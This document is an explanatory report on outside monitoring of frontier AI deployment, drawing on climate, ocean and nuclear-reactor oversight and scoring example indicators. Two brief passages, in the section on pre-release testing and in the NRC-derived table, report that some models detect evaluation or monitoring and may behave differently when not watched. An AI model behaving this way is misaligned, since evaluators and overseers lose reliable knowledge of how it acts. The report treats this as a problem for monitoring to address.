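# Standardised Indicators for Monitoring Frontier AI Deployment, Collected by Independent Observers

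## What deployment indicators are and why outsiders would collect them

Deployment indicators are repeated measurements of how people and organisations use AI models and of what goes wrong when they do. Researchers, and lately some government bodies, have become interested in a short list of such indicators, defined the same way for every company that builds the most capable models and collected by someone other than those companies. As of October 2026, no complete system of this kind is known to exist, but someone might build one from the existing proposals, voluntary company statistics, incident databases and one-off assessments.

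An indicator is a quantity with a fixed definition, measured repeatedly as a proxy for something a decision-maker needs to know. For example, nobody can observe the cost of living directly, so a statistics office prices much the same basket of goods every month and publishes the change as the inflation rate, which a central bank considers when setting interest rates. The basket is a crude proxy for any one household's spending, but the inflation rate is still useful because the method changes little from month to month and the shops whose prices are used do not calculate the result.

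A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Deployment means any real use of a model, whether by the public, by business customers or by the developer's own staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) identifies several legal frameworks under which a company that uses its own system counts as deploying it, although in everyday speech the word usually refers to a product launch.

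Writers disagree about where internal deployment begins. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines it as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately drops the exclusivity requirement and defines it by whether the model does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. The first definition excludes a publicly sold coding model that its maker also uses to edit the software that trains the next model, which seems wrong for any monitoring purpose. The second includes that use but leaves out ordinary office use. The broadest definition works best for counting, and it covers any use of a model inside the company that built it, including models never released to the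 public. Such use can differ a good deal from what customers see. Staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal research system may be able to run code on company servers, which a public chatbot cannot do.

An independent observer is a person or organisation that measures the deployment of a company's model without answering to that company. A statistics agency or university group could qualify, but a developer that publishes figures about its own customers does not, however carefully it compiles them.

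### Who can see what

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot. One organisation provides the underlying model, another hosts it, and a third adds safety filters and knowledge about its own business. Users then personalise the chatbot further. Each party controls a component and may not see the whole chain.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points out that the records are also held by different parties. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model. The cloud host processes the requests, so it can count them by region or by the customer's industry. The application builder knows what its product is for and receives the users' data. The host handles that data too and may process it anonymously for safety monitoring or commercial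 reasons, but application builders and users often expect the host to keep it private. Only the user knows what happened next, for instance whether a patient acted on the advice. The person harmed may not be a user, and a job applicant whose CV a model ranked badly, for example, has no log of the model's use.

One company can hold several of these positions. OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT. But Duolingo provides the application when people learn languages with OpenAI's GPT-4 in Duolingo Max, and Microsoft hosts Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral developed. A developer may therefore know a lot about the people using its model in one product and little about those using the same model in another. Use of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is even harder to track. Observers can at least ask the host when an application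 builder runs one on rented cloud servers, but if thousands of people run it on their own machines, indicators based on providers' records will miss that use.

### Why tests before release do not settle it

Developers and outside evaluators already test frontier models before release. One reason to collect indicators after release as well is that these tests have limits. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can give different outputs for the same input, that controlled settings leave out the variety of real interactions, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated and may behave differently when they are not. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users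 will.

Better tests could fix only some of that, because testing a model can't show how many people will use it or for what. Suppose a test finds dangerous advice in one out of a thousand medical answers. If people ask the model ten thousand medical questions, they will get about ten dangerous answers, and if they ask ten million, they will get about ten thousand. The harm also depends on whether anyone acts on the advice, which no laboratory test records. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that capability assessments measure what a model can do, while risk also depends on likelihood and severity in the world.

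The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. The study shows that good scores do not rule out bad answers in use, but not how common bad answers are in general. Monitoring detects a harm only once it has begun, which makes it a poor way to learn about a catastrophe, so testing is still needed alongside indicators.

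### Three kinds of information

Stein and colleagues divide what people can learn about a model after its release into three kinds. The first, model integration and usage, covers how a model reaches the market, which applications run on it, and which industries adopt it. Hosts usually hold this information, and Stein and colleagues suggest data points such as the total volume of requests and the volume by sector or region. Outsiders can get a rough version without help from AI companies, as the US Census Bureau does when it surveys businesses about their use of AI.

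Application usage is what happens within a product. Observers would want to know whether a request is for CV screening or therapy, and whether the model can operate tools such as a web browser. This information usually comes from application builders. Chat logs that users agree to share contain far more detail than any count, but they raise privacy problems, and users who know they are sharing are a biased sample.

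Impact and incident information covers harms, near misses and slower effects on society, such as changes in employment. Outside observation is usually a better source for this than company records. Companies do hold some relevant numbers, such as how many requests they declined and how many accounts they closed for misuse. Stein and colleagues warn that requiring companies to report misuse gives them a reason to detect less of it, and that the published details may help attackers.

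They mainly argue for combining the three kinds of data, which they call interconnected monitoring. Their example is recruitment, where heavy reliance on a few AI systems could spread the same discrimination across many employers. To extend their example, integration data might show that most recruitment software in a country runs on two models, and application data might show that the software ranks applicants rather than just organising their files. If a report then found that one of the models marks down certain names, someone with the other two kinds of data could estimate how many applicants the same model had ranked, and would know which companies to contact.

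Ziosi and colleagues still use the same three categories in 2026, and describe current practice as largely voluntary, fragmented and weakly standardised. The categories fit internal deployment less well, because one company may be the developer, host, application builder and user, so no second party holds even a partial copy of the records. Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting openly on internally deployed models.

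### Where the idea came from

Much of the early thinking came from the AI Index, a Stanford University project that tracks progress in AI. In October 2019 it held a workshop with more than 150 people from fields such as economics, law and engineering. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarised the discussion as six problems, most of which concerned research output, technical progress and the economy. The sixth was how to measure the risks and threats of deployed systems, and here the paper mostly lists open questions, such as which metrics could track fake news or violations of privacy. At the workshop, the economist Susan Athey described a problem that applies to every indicator since. Decision-makers cannot wait ten years for the outcome they care about, so they need a quick measure that predicts it, but improving that measure can work directly against the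 outcome.

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposes that governments track AI as they routinely track inflation and road traffic. It distinguishes measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is doing so continually so that changes show up. Its example is facial analysis. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades tested commercial systems once and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continually.

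In a footnote to that paper, Whittlestone and Clark say they do not want governments to have more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer gets. This now looks like the paper's main limitation. Customer access is enough for testing facial recognition, because the tester supplies the photographs, but not for learning how people use a chatbot, because a customer can see how the model answers but not what other customers ask. Three years later, Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to request data from the companies, by agreement or by law.

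Jack Clark co-wrote the 2020 paper while at OpenAI and the 2021 paper while at Anthropic, so the call for outside measurement came partly from within the industry. Whether outsiders should collect the indicators is still open to dispute. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the major regulations and standards place the main duty to monitor on the organisations that develop, provide or deploy the systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that developers are best placed to monitor research automation because the most informative figures, such as the share of code that AI agents write, are proprietary.

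There is a strong case for companies keeping the raw records, but outsiders should probably set the definitions, check the figures and publish them. No developer can see its competitors' figures, so none can produce a total for the industry or check that two companies mean the same thing by an incident. Companies also have reasons not to be candid. Charnock and colleagues observe that a company which admits to running its models with little human oversight invites scrutiny from regulators and the press. Stein and colleagues warn, citing research on drug safety, that monitoring paid for by industry can be of low quality. However, outside collection costs money, and it can compromise privacy and reveal trade secrets (a breakdown of use by sector, for example, shows rivals where the market is still open).

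### What practitioners reported in 2026

The fullest picture of current practice is NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside specialists and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. From this material they derived six categories of monitoring. The table pairs each category with one difficulty raised in the workshops or the literature.

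| Category | What it measures | A reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers to check outputs against arrive late, cost too much or never come |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Logs lie scattered across distributed infrastructure |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little insight into who the users are and what they intend |
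| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and rules | Many organisations do not track violations of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects | Incident logs miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Other complaints applied to all six. Participants wanted standards but had none they trusted; one said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Public incident databases each use their own criteria, and participants thought that incident monitoring relies too heavily on news coverage. Outside evaluations are often done only once. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Anyone who bases a list of indicators on what companies already count risks doing the same.

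One reported barrier raises the question of whether a common list of indicators is possible. Much monitoring depends on the use case, and one participant complained that metrics are computed differently for every use case, which prevents anyone from building shared tools. A measure of accuracy that suits a tutoring product may be meaningless for a coding agent. The likely solution is to limit a common list to quantities that make sense for every use, such as volume of use or serious incidents, although these will provide little information about quality in any particular use.

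Rao and colleagues limited the NIST work to the AI system and the components it directly interacts with. They left out adoption, economic trends and effects on society, so solving every problem they list would still not reveal how much people use AI. The workshop evidence consists of anonymous remarks from notes, so it shows which difficulties practitioners raised in spring 2025 but not how common each one is.

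Nothing published since fills the gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes current outside assessment as "one-off snapshots with unknown shelf-life", in which a few developers take part voluntarily. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still lists as an open question what minimal set of capability indicators companies should report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has a detailed framework, with 130 indicators at its lowest level, but they rate how prepared countries are, for example whether a country has a national AI safety institute. A country could therefore score well without anyone there knowing what people use frontier models for.

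The parts of a system for monitoring deployment therefore have to come from different sources. Climate science has a method for choosing a few quantities, called "essential variables", that everyone agrees to keep measuring. The closest precedent for monitoring how developers use AI internally is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with working access to a company's internal models, records and staff.

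## How climate, ocean and biodiversity monitoring chose a few variables

An essential variable is one that a monitoring community has agreed to measure everywhere and indefinitely, because the data are needed and feasible to collect. Climate scientists developed the idea in the 1990s, when core observing networks were declining in many countries and knowledge of the climate had large gaps. They called for systematic observation of a limited set of critical variables. Oceanographers and ecologists later drew up their own lists. Each group had to decide what to leave out, which is also the hard part of choosing AI indicators.

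### The climate list

The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS), an international programme sponsored by the World Meteorological Organization and three other bodies, drew up the first Essential Climate Variables in the late 1990s. The current list includes precipitation, sea level and glaciers.

*The Concept of Essential Climate Variables* (Bojinski, Verstraete and colleagues, 2014) gives three criteria for choosing a variable: relevance, feasibility and cost-effectiveness. According to GCOS's *About Essential Climate Variables*, a variable is relevant if it is critical for characterising the climate system and its changes. It is feasible if scientists can observe or derive it globally with proven, well-understood methods. It is cost-effective if producing and archiving the data is affordable, which mostly means relying on coordinated networks, proven technology and any existing historical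 records. The last two criteria overlap considerably, and both favour quantities that somebody already measures.

An entry on the list often covers several measurements. "Glaciers", for instance, includes glacier area, change in elevation and change in mass. GCOS used to call these measurable items "products" and now calls them "quantities". *GCOS ECV Rationalization*, a set of slides by Thorne from late 2024, counts 55 variables and 200 products, so there are nearly four times as many items to measure as there are variables. A short list of AI indicators would probably grow in the same way, since "serious incidents" would soon need to be split by kind of harm.

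Until recently, variables were added to the list informally. A group of experts, very often connected to one of GCOS's three panels (for atmosphere, ocean and land), submitted a proposal. The panel judged it against the three criteria, and the GCOS Steering Committee made the final decision. Thorne, who chaired the team that revised the list, describes this as best practice rather than a formal process. It covered only new variables, not the products under them. In the new process, proposers justify their variable on a template, and the panels evaluate it using written criteria and a set timetable. A new board drawn from all the panels also has a defined role, and quantities have their own submission route.

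The new process was part of a wider revision, in which GCOS asked whether all 55 variables were still essential and sensibly grouped. Its experts drafted a new list in 2024, consulted selected stakeholders and opened a later version to public review in 2025. In *OOPC, GCOS and ECV Rationalization*, Yu, Martín Míguez and Speich (2026) told the steering committee for ocean observing that the list was down to 41 variables by March 2026, mostly through better grouping. The 2024 draft, for example, merged near-surface air temperature with air temperature higher up.

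The revision cuts the number of variables by about a quarter, but the number of quantities to measure by only about an eighth. CEOS's *WGClimate-24 & GHG-TT-7 Minutes* (2026), the record of a meeting of space agencies' climate specialists, gives the new number of quantities as 174. The official count of variables is still 55, because the new list takes effect only when the next implementation plan appears in 2028, according to GCOS's *ECV Rationalization*.

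### Saying how accurately and how often

Observers who agree to measure sea level also need to specify where, how often and how accurately to measure it. GCOS's monitoring principles include setting these requirements before engineers design the observing system. Observers must sample often enough to show daily, seasonal, yearly and longer changes. Thermometer readings taken only at noon, for instance, could not show that nights were warming faster than days.

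The principles also separate accuracy from stability, which is whether the error stays the same over time. Stability can matter more for tracking a trend. Suppose an AI provider counts agent sessions, in which a model carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser. If the provider always misses 30% of sessions, its total will be too low but its growth rate will still be correct. If it misses 30% in one quarter and 10% in the next, use will appear to grow by 29% (0.9 divided by 0.7) even if it hasn't changed. For similar reasons, GCOS asks operators to document every change of instrument or method and to run old and new instruments side by side for a while.

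Who gets to write the requirements is still disputed. GCOS has tried to base them on what users need, regardless of what current technology can deliver. At the space agencies' meeting, Vincent-Henri Peuch of the European weather centre ECMWF called this goal somewhat flawed and asked why GCOS should list requirements that may never be achieved. Mark Dowell of the European Commission wanted GCOS to propose a protocol for setting requirements, with the agencies involved. The CEOS minutes also record a wish for requirements that help justify the agencies' programmes.

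Peuch has a point, because a requirement that nobody can meet gives engineers little guidance. But the data suppliers are asking to influence the standard their own data must meet. This is tolerable when the supplier is a space agency, which gains nothing from a particular sea level. In AI, the supplier would often be the company being observed, so a similar request from a developer deserves more suspicion, even though its engineers may be the only people who know what the logs contain.

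### The ocean list and its readiness levels

The Global Ocean Observing System (GOOS), which the United Nations set up in 1991, took the idea from climate science and changed the test. After a conference in Venice in 2009, a task team wrote the Framework for Ocean Observing, which UNESCO published in 2012. It organised ocean observing around variables rather than instruments, programmes or regions. A ship, a drifting float and a satellite can all measure surface temperature, so the framework starts with what people need to know about temperature and then moves to which of them should supply it. The equivalent for AI would be to define "agent hours" once and ask every company for that figure, instead of accepting whatever each company's dashboard shows.

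GOOS's expert panels judge a candidate variable on impact and feasibility. *GOOS Essential Ocean Variables* (2026) explains that impact covers gaps in scientific knowledge and the needs of users in three areas: climate, forecasts and warnings, and ocean health. Feasibility means that collecting or estimating the variable worldwide is technically and economically realistic, with proven and ethical methods. Cost is therefore part of feasibility rather than a separate criterion. The panels also consider whether the data will reach the systems that people use. The 2012 framework gives the reason for being selective: "we cannot measure everything everywhere, nor do we need to".

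The framework's most useful addition is a scale of readiness. A variable is at the concept stage while experts set out the idea and other experts review it. In the pilot stage, people test parts of the measuring system and prepare them for large-scale use. The variable is mature once those parts have become a sustained piece of the global system. Tanhua, McCurdy and colleagues (2019) note in *What We Have Learned From the Framework for Ocean Observing* that readiness applies separately to the requirements, the observations and the data, so observers may have a good sensor but no agreed standard for its readings.

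Ocean bottom pressure shows how the scale works. Experts proposed it to the physics panel in 2018, but it did not meet the feasibility requirements. Its supporters, working with a deep-ocean observing project, showed that the measurement was possible, defined the accuracy and coverage needed, and planned a pilot using undersea cables. GOOS accepted the variable as mature in 2022 and recognised the cable project as an emerging observing network in 2024.

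A panel writes a specification sheet for each variable. The sheet for inorganic carbon begins with the phenomena of interest, such as ocean acidification. It then lists the sub-variables that observers must measure, including acidity and total alkalinity, and the supporting variables needed to interpret them, such as salinity. It also lists the products that analysts can calculate, such as the flow of carbon dioxide between air and sea, and gives the scales in space and time at which observers have to measure. A similar sheet for AI would list exposure (the amount of use during which an incident could have happened) as a supporting variable for incident counts, because a count means little without it.

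GOOS now recognises 36 Essential Ocean Variables: 13 physical, eight biogeochemical, 12 biological and three cross-disciplinary. As with the climate list, for years the selection process was internal, largely undocumented and hard for outsiders to follow. Since 2024, proposals have gone to the relevant panel, then to public review and then to the GOOS Steering Committee. Unsuccessful proposals can return to the concept or pilot stage.

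*GOOS Essential Ocean Variables* traces Essential Biodiversity Variables to a 2013 paper by Pereira and colleagues. The Group on Earth Observations Biodiversity Observation Network developed them for land, fresh water and sea, and connected them to the international Convention on Biological Diversity. They are one step further from the raw measurement because they combine observations of genes, species, communities or ecosystems. Fish counts, for example, are an ocean variable. Ecologists can combine repeated counts with maps and models to estimate how a population's total mass changes, and that estimate is a biodiversity variable. The same fieldwork can serve several lists, which is one reason the organisations try to keep their definitions aligned. Seagrass surveys, for example, provide data for both the ocean list and a climate variable for marine habitats.

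### Growing lists, missing variables and missing money

Lists of essential variables tend to grow. The climate list started relatively small, according to IPCC's *GCOS ECV Rationalization*, and grew to 55. At a 2019 conference, the ocean community produced many papers proposing further "essential" variables, some of them specific to the Southern Ocean, the deep sea or the coasts. *GOOS Essential Ocean Variables* treats this as a sign of success, but warns that the label will lose its value if every variable gets it. It proposes letting regional groups keep their own lists outside the global one and absorbing some candidates as sub-variables. GOOS has also committed to regular reviews, which could lead it to withdraw a variable. These rules are sensible, but withdrawing a variable is harder than regrouping the list because it means telling specialists that their measurement is no longer essential.

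Another criticism is that a feasibility test favours whatever instruments already record, and there is some evidence for this. The National Academies' *Sustaining Ocean Observations to Understand Future Changes in Earth's Climate* (2017) found that GCOS's plan had steered investment mainly towards physical variables. The first ocean variables were physical ones carried over from the climate list, GOOS completed its biological list only in 2018, and few of the early variables dealt with the deep ocean. GOOS responds to this criticism with its readiness scale, which lets an important variable stay in the concept phase while people work out how to measure it. GCOS tells operators to give high priority to poorly observed quantities and regions with little data. Bottom pressure suggests that GOOS's approach can work, but it took a group of experts willing to spend four years on the problem. A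 variable without such a group could remain in the concept phase for a long time.

The most serious complaint is that agreeing on a list does not pay for measuring the variables on it. UNESCO's ocean commission unanimously endorsed the Framework for Ocean Observing in 2012, but Tanhua and colleagues report that the endorsement brought no increase in the commission's budget for GOOS, and that core funding fell in real terms. GOOS paid for its larger programme of work with short-term grants and help from various institutions. The problem persists. The European research initiative JPI Climate held a workshop because of escalating threats to GCOS and the variables it monitors, according to its *Equinox Stocktake Event Report* (2026). *Planning the Climate Observing Systems of the Future*, a conference abstract, describes climate observation as a zero-sum contest in which important scientific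 questions compete for money.

There is some evidence that the lists influence funding. The National Academies credit the GCOS plan with guiding American and international investment over a decade. More and more funding agencies ask ocean projects to take the essential variables into account, and the European Union's Copernicus programme builds its marine service on them. A list can also affect which data countries share. The World Meteorological Organization's data policy requires countries to exchange data on the physical ocean variables, but only recommends it for the biological ones that are also climate variables. This evidence suggests that a list helps direct money that funders have already decided to spend, but does not reliably bring in more. A proposal for AI indicators should therefore also name a funder.

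### Scoring five AI indicators

The ocean test is simple enough to try on AI. The example here is illustrative, because no expert panel has scored these indicators and another person could reasonably change several of the numbers.

Each candidate gets one to three points for impact and one to three for feasibility. Three points for impact means that a bad figure could be reason enough for a regulator or company to change course, and two means that the figure mainly helps people interpret other evidence. Three points for feasibility means that an outsider could collect the figure from every frontier developer now. Two means that the records probably exist but the definitions need work, and one means that something necessary is missing. A candidate with at least two points on both goes to a pilot. One with three for impact but one for feasibility stays on the list as a concept, and the rest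 drop out.

| Candidate indicator | Impact | Feasibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hours by sector | 2 | 2 | Pilot |
| Serious incidents per million agent sessions | 3 | 1 | Concept |
| Share of actions taken without human approval | 3 | 2 | Pilot |
| Time from incident to report | 2 | 2 | Pilot |
| Undisclosed model changes | 2 | 1 | Dropped in this form |

Agent hours by sector remain on the list because cloud hosts can already sort requests by the customer's industry. The definition still needs work. If an agent starts ten copies of itself and they all run for an hour, somebody has to decide whether that counts as one hour or ten. A faster model may also do the same work in less time, so hours could fall while the amount of work rises.

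The share of actions taken without human approval matters because it shows how much people let agents do unsupervised. A product's logs can record whether the software stopped and waited for a person. However, the measure would count reading a file the same as sending a payment, and a user may approve everything in advance with one click. A pilot could count only actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Of the three remaining indicators, this one is the least certain to stay. If logs turned out to vary too much between application builders, its feasibility score would drop to one and it would go back to being a concept.

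Calculating the time from incident to report takes only two dates, and the report's recipient already has one of them. This indicator measures how quickly companies report, not safety, and it covers only reported incidents. A company that reported three trivial incidents within a day and concealed a serious one would score very well. The figure should therefore appear next to the number and severity of reported incidents.

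Most readers would probably want the incident rate first, but it fails on feasibility. Observers would need an agreed definition of a serious incident, a way of finding unreported incidents, and session totals from every company. Public incident databases do not yet share even a definition. Adding the importance and feasibility scores together would have hidden this weakness by giving the incident rate four points, the same as agent hours. In 2018, GOOS did not let the importance of bottom pressure make up for its poor feasibility, and the same rule makes sense here. Companies could begin supplying session totals in the meantime, so that the denominator is available once a definition is agreed.

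A company's disclosures cannot include undisclosed model changes. Outsiders can send a public chatbot the same questions every week and look for a shift in its answers. But answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, a new safety filter can look like a new model, and outsiders cannot question a model that only the company's staff can reach. It would be better to require a dated record of every change, much as GCOS asks for the history of every instrument, and to use the weekly questions to check that record. The record would mainly help people interpret the other indicators.

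In this example, the feasibility test delays one of the two most important candidates and passes two less important ones, as critics of such tests would predict. It seems right to follow the ocean community and publish the concepts together with the pilots, stating what each concept still lacks. Otherwise readers may assume that the three candidates that passed are the three most important.

### Where AI differs from the climate

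Unlike the climate, a company can change its behaviour in response to an indicator. Sometimes that is the purpose, as when a developer sees a bad figure and fixes the product. But a company can also improve the figure without improving the product. Suppose agents take 100 actions, 40 of them without approval. If the developer adds 100 trivial steps that each ask the user to click "OK", the share without approval falls from 40% to 20%, although the agents still take the same 40 unapproved actions. Susan Athey raised this problem at the AI Index workshop. The temptation grows if an indicator has an action threshold, a value at which a named body must act.

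The criteria for choosing climate and ocean variables don't include how easily someone could manipulate them, because manipulation is rarely a concern for rainfall or salinity. An AI list needs that criterion. Time from incident to report would score worse on it than on feasibility, since a company could shorten the time by counting an incident as starting only when its lawyers confirmed it.

Climate scientists can also take their own measurements. Thorne's draft removed human greenhouse gas emissions and human water use from the climate list, but it kept the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Emissions come from many separate sources, whereas anyone with the right instrument can sample the air without permission from power station operators. AI use has no comparable shared source that outsiders can sample. Most of its traces stay in the records of separate companies, and the nearest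 substitutes, such as user surveys and public incident reports, are much coarser. The essential-variable method can help people decide what to ask for, but it was designed for observers who could usually install their own instruments.

These programmes also work slowly. GCOS published its first full set of requirements in 2010, more than a decade after the first list. Bottom pressure took four years to go from rejection to acceptance, and the current revision of the climate list will take about as long. That pace suits climatologists, who traditionally average the weather over 30 years to describe a normal climate, but it is too slow for AI observers. A list drawn up at the 2019 AI Index workshop, with its questions about fake news and privacy, would probably have left out agents, and a four-year admission process could approve an indicator for a kind of product that people had stopped using.

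Reviewing the list every year would help with this, but frequent changes would make trends hard to see. Observers could reduce this problem by adopting GCOS's division between variables and quantities. They would keep a variable such as "how much AI systems do without supervision" for the long term and revise the quantities under it as products change. The share of payments and deletions made without approval might be the right quantity for today's agents, and something else might replace it in two years. Observers would still have to work out whether the old and new figures were comparable.

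## Connecting an indicator to a decision

The climate and ocean programmes choose what to measure and leave the response to governments. That would probably not be enough for AI deployment, because a company could report a worrying figure every quarter without anyone having to act. To prevent that, people need to agree in advance on the reading, the threshold to compare it with, the person or body who must act, and the step they must take. For example, if more than 5% of an agent's payments in a quarter go through without human approval, a rule might require the developer's head of safety to restore the approval requirement within a week.

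The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a complete system of this kind, the Reactor Oversight Process, for the country's commercial reactors since April 2000.

### Who supplies and checks the reactor figures

The process covers reactor safety, radiation safety and protection against sabotage. NRC's *ROP Framework* divides these areas into seven "cornerstones", such as emergency preparedness. The NRC's public summary lists 17 performance indicators, including leaks from the cooling system and the condition of the emergency power supply. For security, the public learns only whether the result is Green, the best colour, or something worse.

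The utilities that run the plants collect the data themselves. They send it to the NRC about 21 days after each quarter ends, according to NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual chapter that governs the system. The NRC (2002) told utilities in a notice that submitting the data was "strictly voluntary". The definitions come from an NRC-accepted guideline by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association (NRC's *Performance Indicator Verification*, 2024).

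The companies under observation write the definitions and supply the figures, an arrangement that is tolerable for independent monitoring because the NRC can check what they report. It stations two resident inspectors at every operating plant, and its routine inspections include verifying the reported indicators. Under NRC's *Discrepant or Unreported Performance Indicator Data* (2026), inspectors gather the evidence themselves if a utility stops reporting, makes major or repeated errors, or loses the NRC's confidence. The NRC has largely given up fines for ordinary problems, but it still fines utilities that wilfully misreport required information. An AI regulator could accept voluntary figures on similar terms, but only if it had staff who could verify them on site.

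### From a shutdown to a colour

One of the indicators counts unplanned scrams. A scram is a rapid shutdown of a reactor, which either the safety system or the control-room staff can start. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the formula:

rate = (unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000) ÷ (hours the reactor was critical in those quarters)

A reactor is critical when it sustains a chain reaction, and 7,000 hours represents a year of operation at 80% of capacity. Two scrams in 6,000 hours give a rate of 2 × 7,000 ÷ 6,000 = 2.33. The indicator turns White above 3.0, Yellow above 6.0 and Red above 25.0, so this plant is Green. A third scram in the same number of hours would raise the rate to 3.5 and turn the indicator White.

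Near a threshold, the number of hours a reactor runs matters as much as the number of scrams. A reactor that ran for all 8,760 hours of a year with three scrams would score only 2.4. The Callaway plant in Missouri had three scrams in the last nine months of 2020 but ran for fewer hours than normal that year. GlobalSpec reports that the NRC therefore moved it up to the second of its five levels of oversight.

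The NRC set the threshold between Green and White from past performance. The industry supplied each plant's highest recorded value, and the NRC chose a round number that would have kept about 95% of plants Green, which leaves some room for bad luck. It rejected the average plus two standard deviations because a few very bad plants would have raised that figure and made the test easier for everyone. The Yellow and Red thresholds come from models of reactor accidents. Yellow starts at the scram rate that would add about one expected case of core damage per 100,000 years of reactor operation, and Red starts at the rate that would add one per 10,000 years.

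Neither method transfers easily to AI. Asking what 95% of plants achieve makes sense with 95 reactors, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and all of them might be doing badly. There is also no accepted model that turns, say, a rate of unapproved payments into a probability of serious harm.

The NRC had to improvise for some indicators too. To set a threshold for emergency drills, its staff inferred from inspection reports that plants had performed about 96% of the key tasks correctly (51 failures in some 1,410). They took the square root of that percentage, which they gave as 9.7 points, as the standard deviation, subtracted it and rounded the result up to 90%. The NRC concedes that this method may not be rigorous. It isn't, because the standard deviation over the 120 or so tasks expected of a plant in two years would be less than two points if failures were independent.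 But the NRC recorded its method, so anyone who wants a different threshold can see which steps to dispute. AI thresholds will need some improvisation as well, and it should be recorded in the same way.

### From a colour to a named official

Inspectors give their own findings the same four colours. The NRC then enters the indicators and findings in a table called the Action Matrix, which determines how closely the agency supervises each plant. The May 2026 version works roughly as follows.

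| Column | What puts a plant there | Who meets the utility | Main step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the utility discovered itself | No special meeting | Routine inspections |
| 2 | Any other White results | A branch chief or division director | An extra inspection of the utility's analysis and repairs |
| 3 | One Yellow result | The regional administrator or a delegate | A deeper inspection, including how far the problem extends |
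| 4 | Several Yellow results or one Red | The executive director for operations, a deputy or a delegate | A broad inspection and a letter recording what the utility has promised |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | The executive director or a deputy or delegate, and also the commissioners | An order to shut down |

A plant stays in its column until it passes the extra inspection, even if its results improve for a quarter. If a White indicator returns to Green before the inspection is complete, the NRC opens a White finding to replace it.

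The matrix also leaves room for judgement. Column 5 has no numerical threshold, and most of the severe measures in Column 4, such as orders, are optional. Officials may depart from the matrix, but the executive director has to approve each exception and tell the commissioners about it. This last rule would be worth copying for AI, where thresholds are likely to be wrong at first, because it would let people overrule a bad threshold while preventing them from quietly ignoring it.

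Quarterly indicators are slow, however. A scram on 2 January does not appear in the figures until late April. The NRC can accept this delay because its inspectors follow up every unplanned scram anyway, as Riti (2026) points out in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, written on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute. The indicator is meant to reveal a pattern across several events. An indicator system for AI would likewise need a separate, much faster way to report emergencies.

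It is unclear how much the process has improved safety. Before it began, NRC staff tried the indicators on 17 reactors that senior managers had already rated. The indicators generally separated the best plants from the worst but were less reliable for identifying average ones, and some of the bad plants had design problems that no indicator covered. The NRC says that American reactors have performed better since 2000, but there is no comparison group, and Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) also credits the utilities and industry bodies. Five of the 95 operating reactors were in Column 2 for 2025, according to *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026).

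### How the rules loosened in 2025 and 2026

The process is now going through its largest revision since it began. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, directed the NRC to look for ways to improve its oversight, and a later executive order directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. In 2025 the NRC began advising inspectors to check the minimum number of samples each procedure allows, instead of aiming for a number between the minimum and the maximum as before.

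On 27 January 2026, the NRC decided to change its Action Matrix (*Commission Voting Record*, 2026), and on 14 May it put the change into its manual (*Change Notice 26-022*, 2026). White findings that a utility discovers itself no longer move its plant out of Column 1, and several White results together no longer move a plant from Column 2 to Column 3.

In March the commissioners also voted to cut back routine inspections. Together with the 2025 changes and security changes proposed at the time, this reduces inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC's reason is that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little. It also changed the test for writing up a minor problem, so inspectors will document fewer findings of very low significance even if the plants stay the same. The staff will decide most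 future changes to the process and may announce them in notes that the NRC doesn't always publish, as Morgan Lewis observes.

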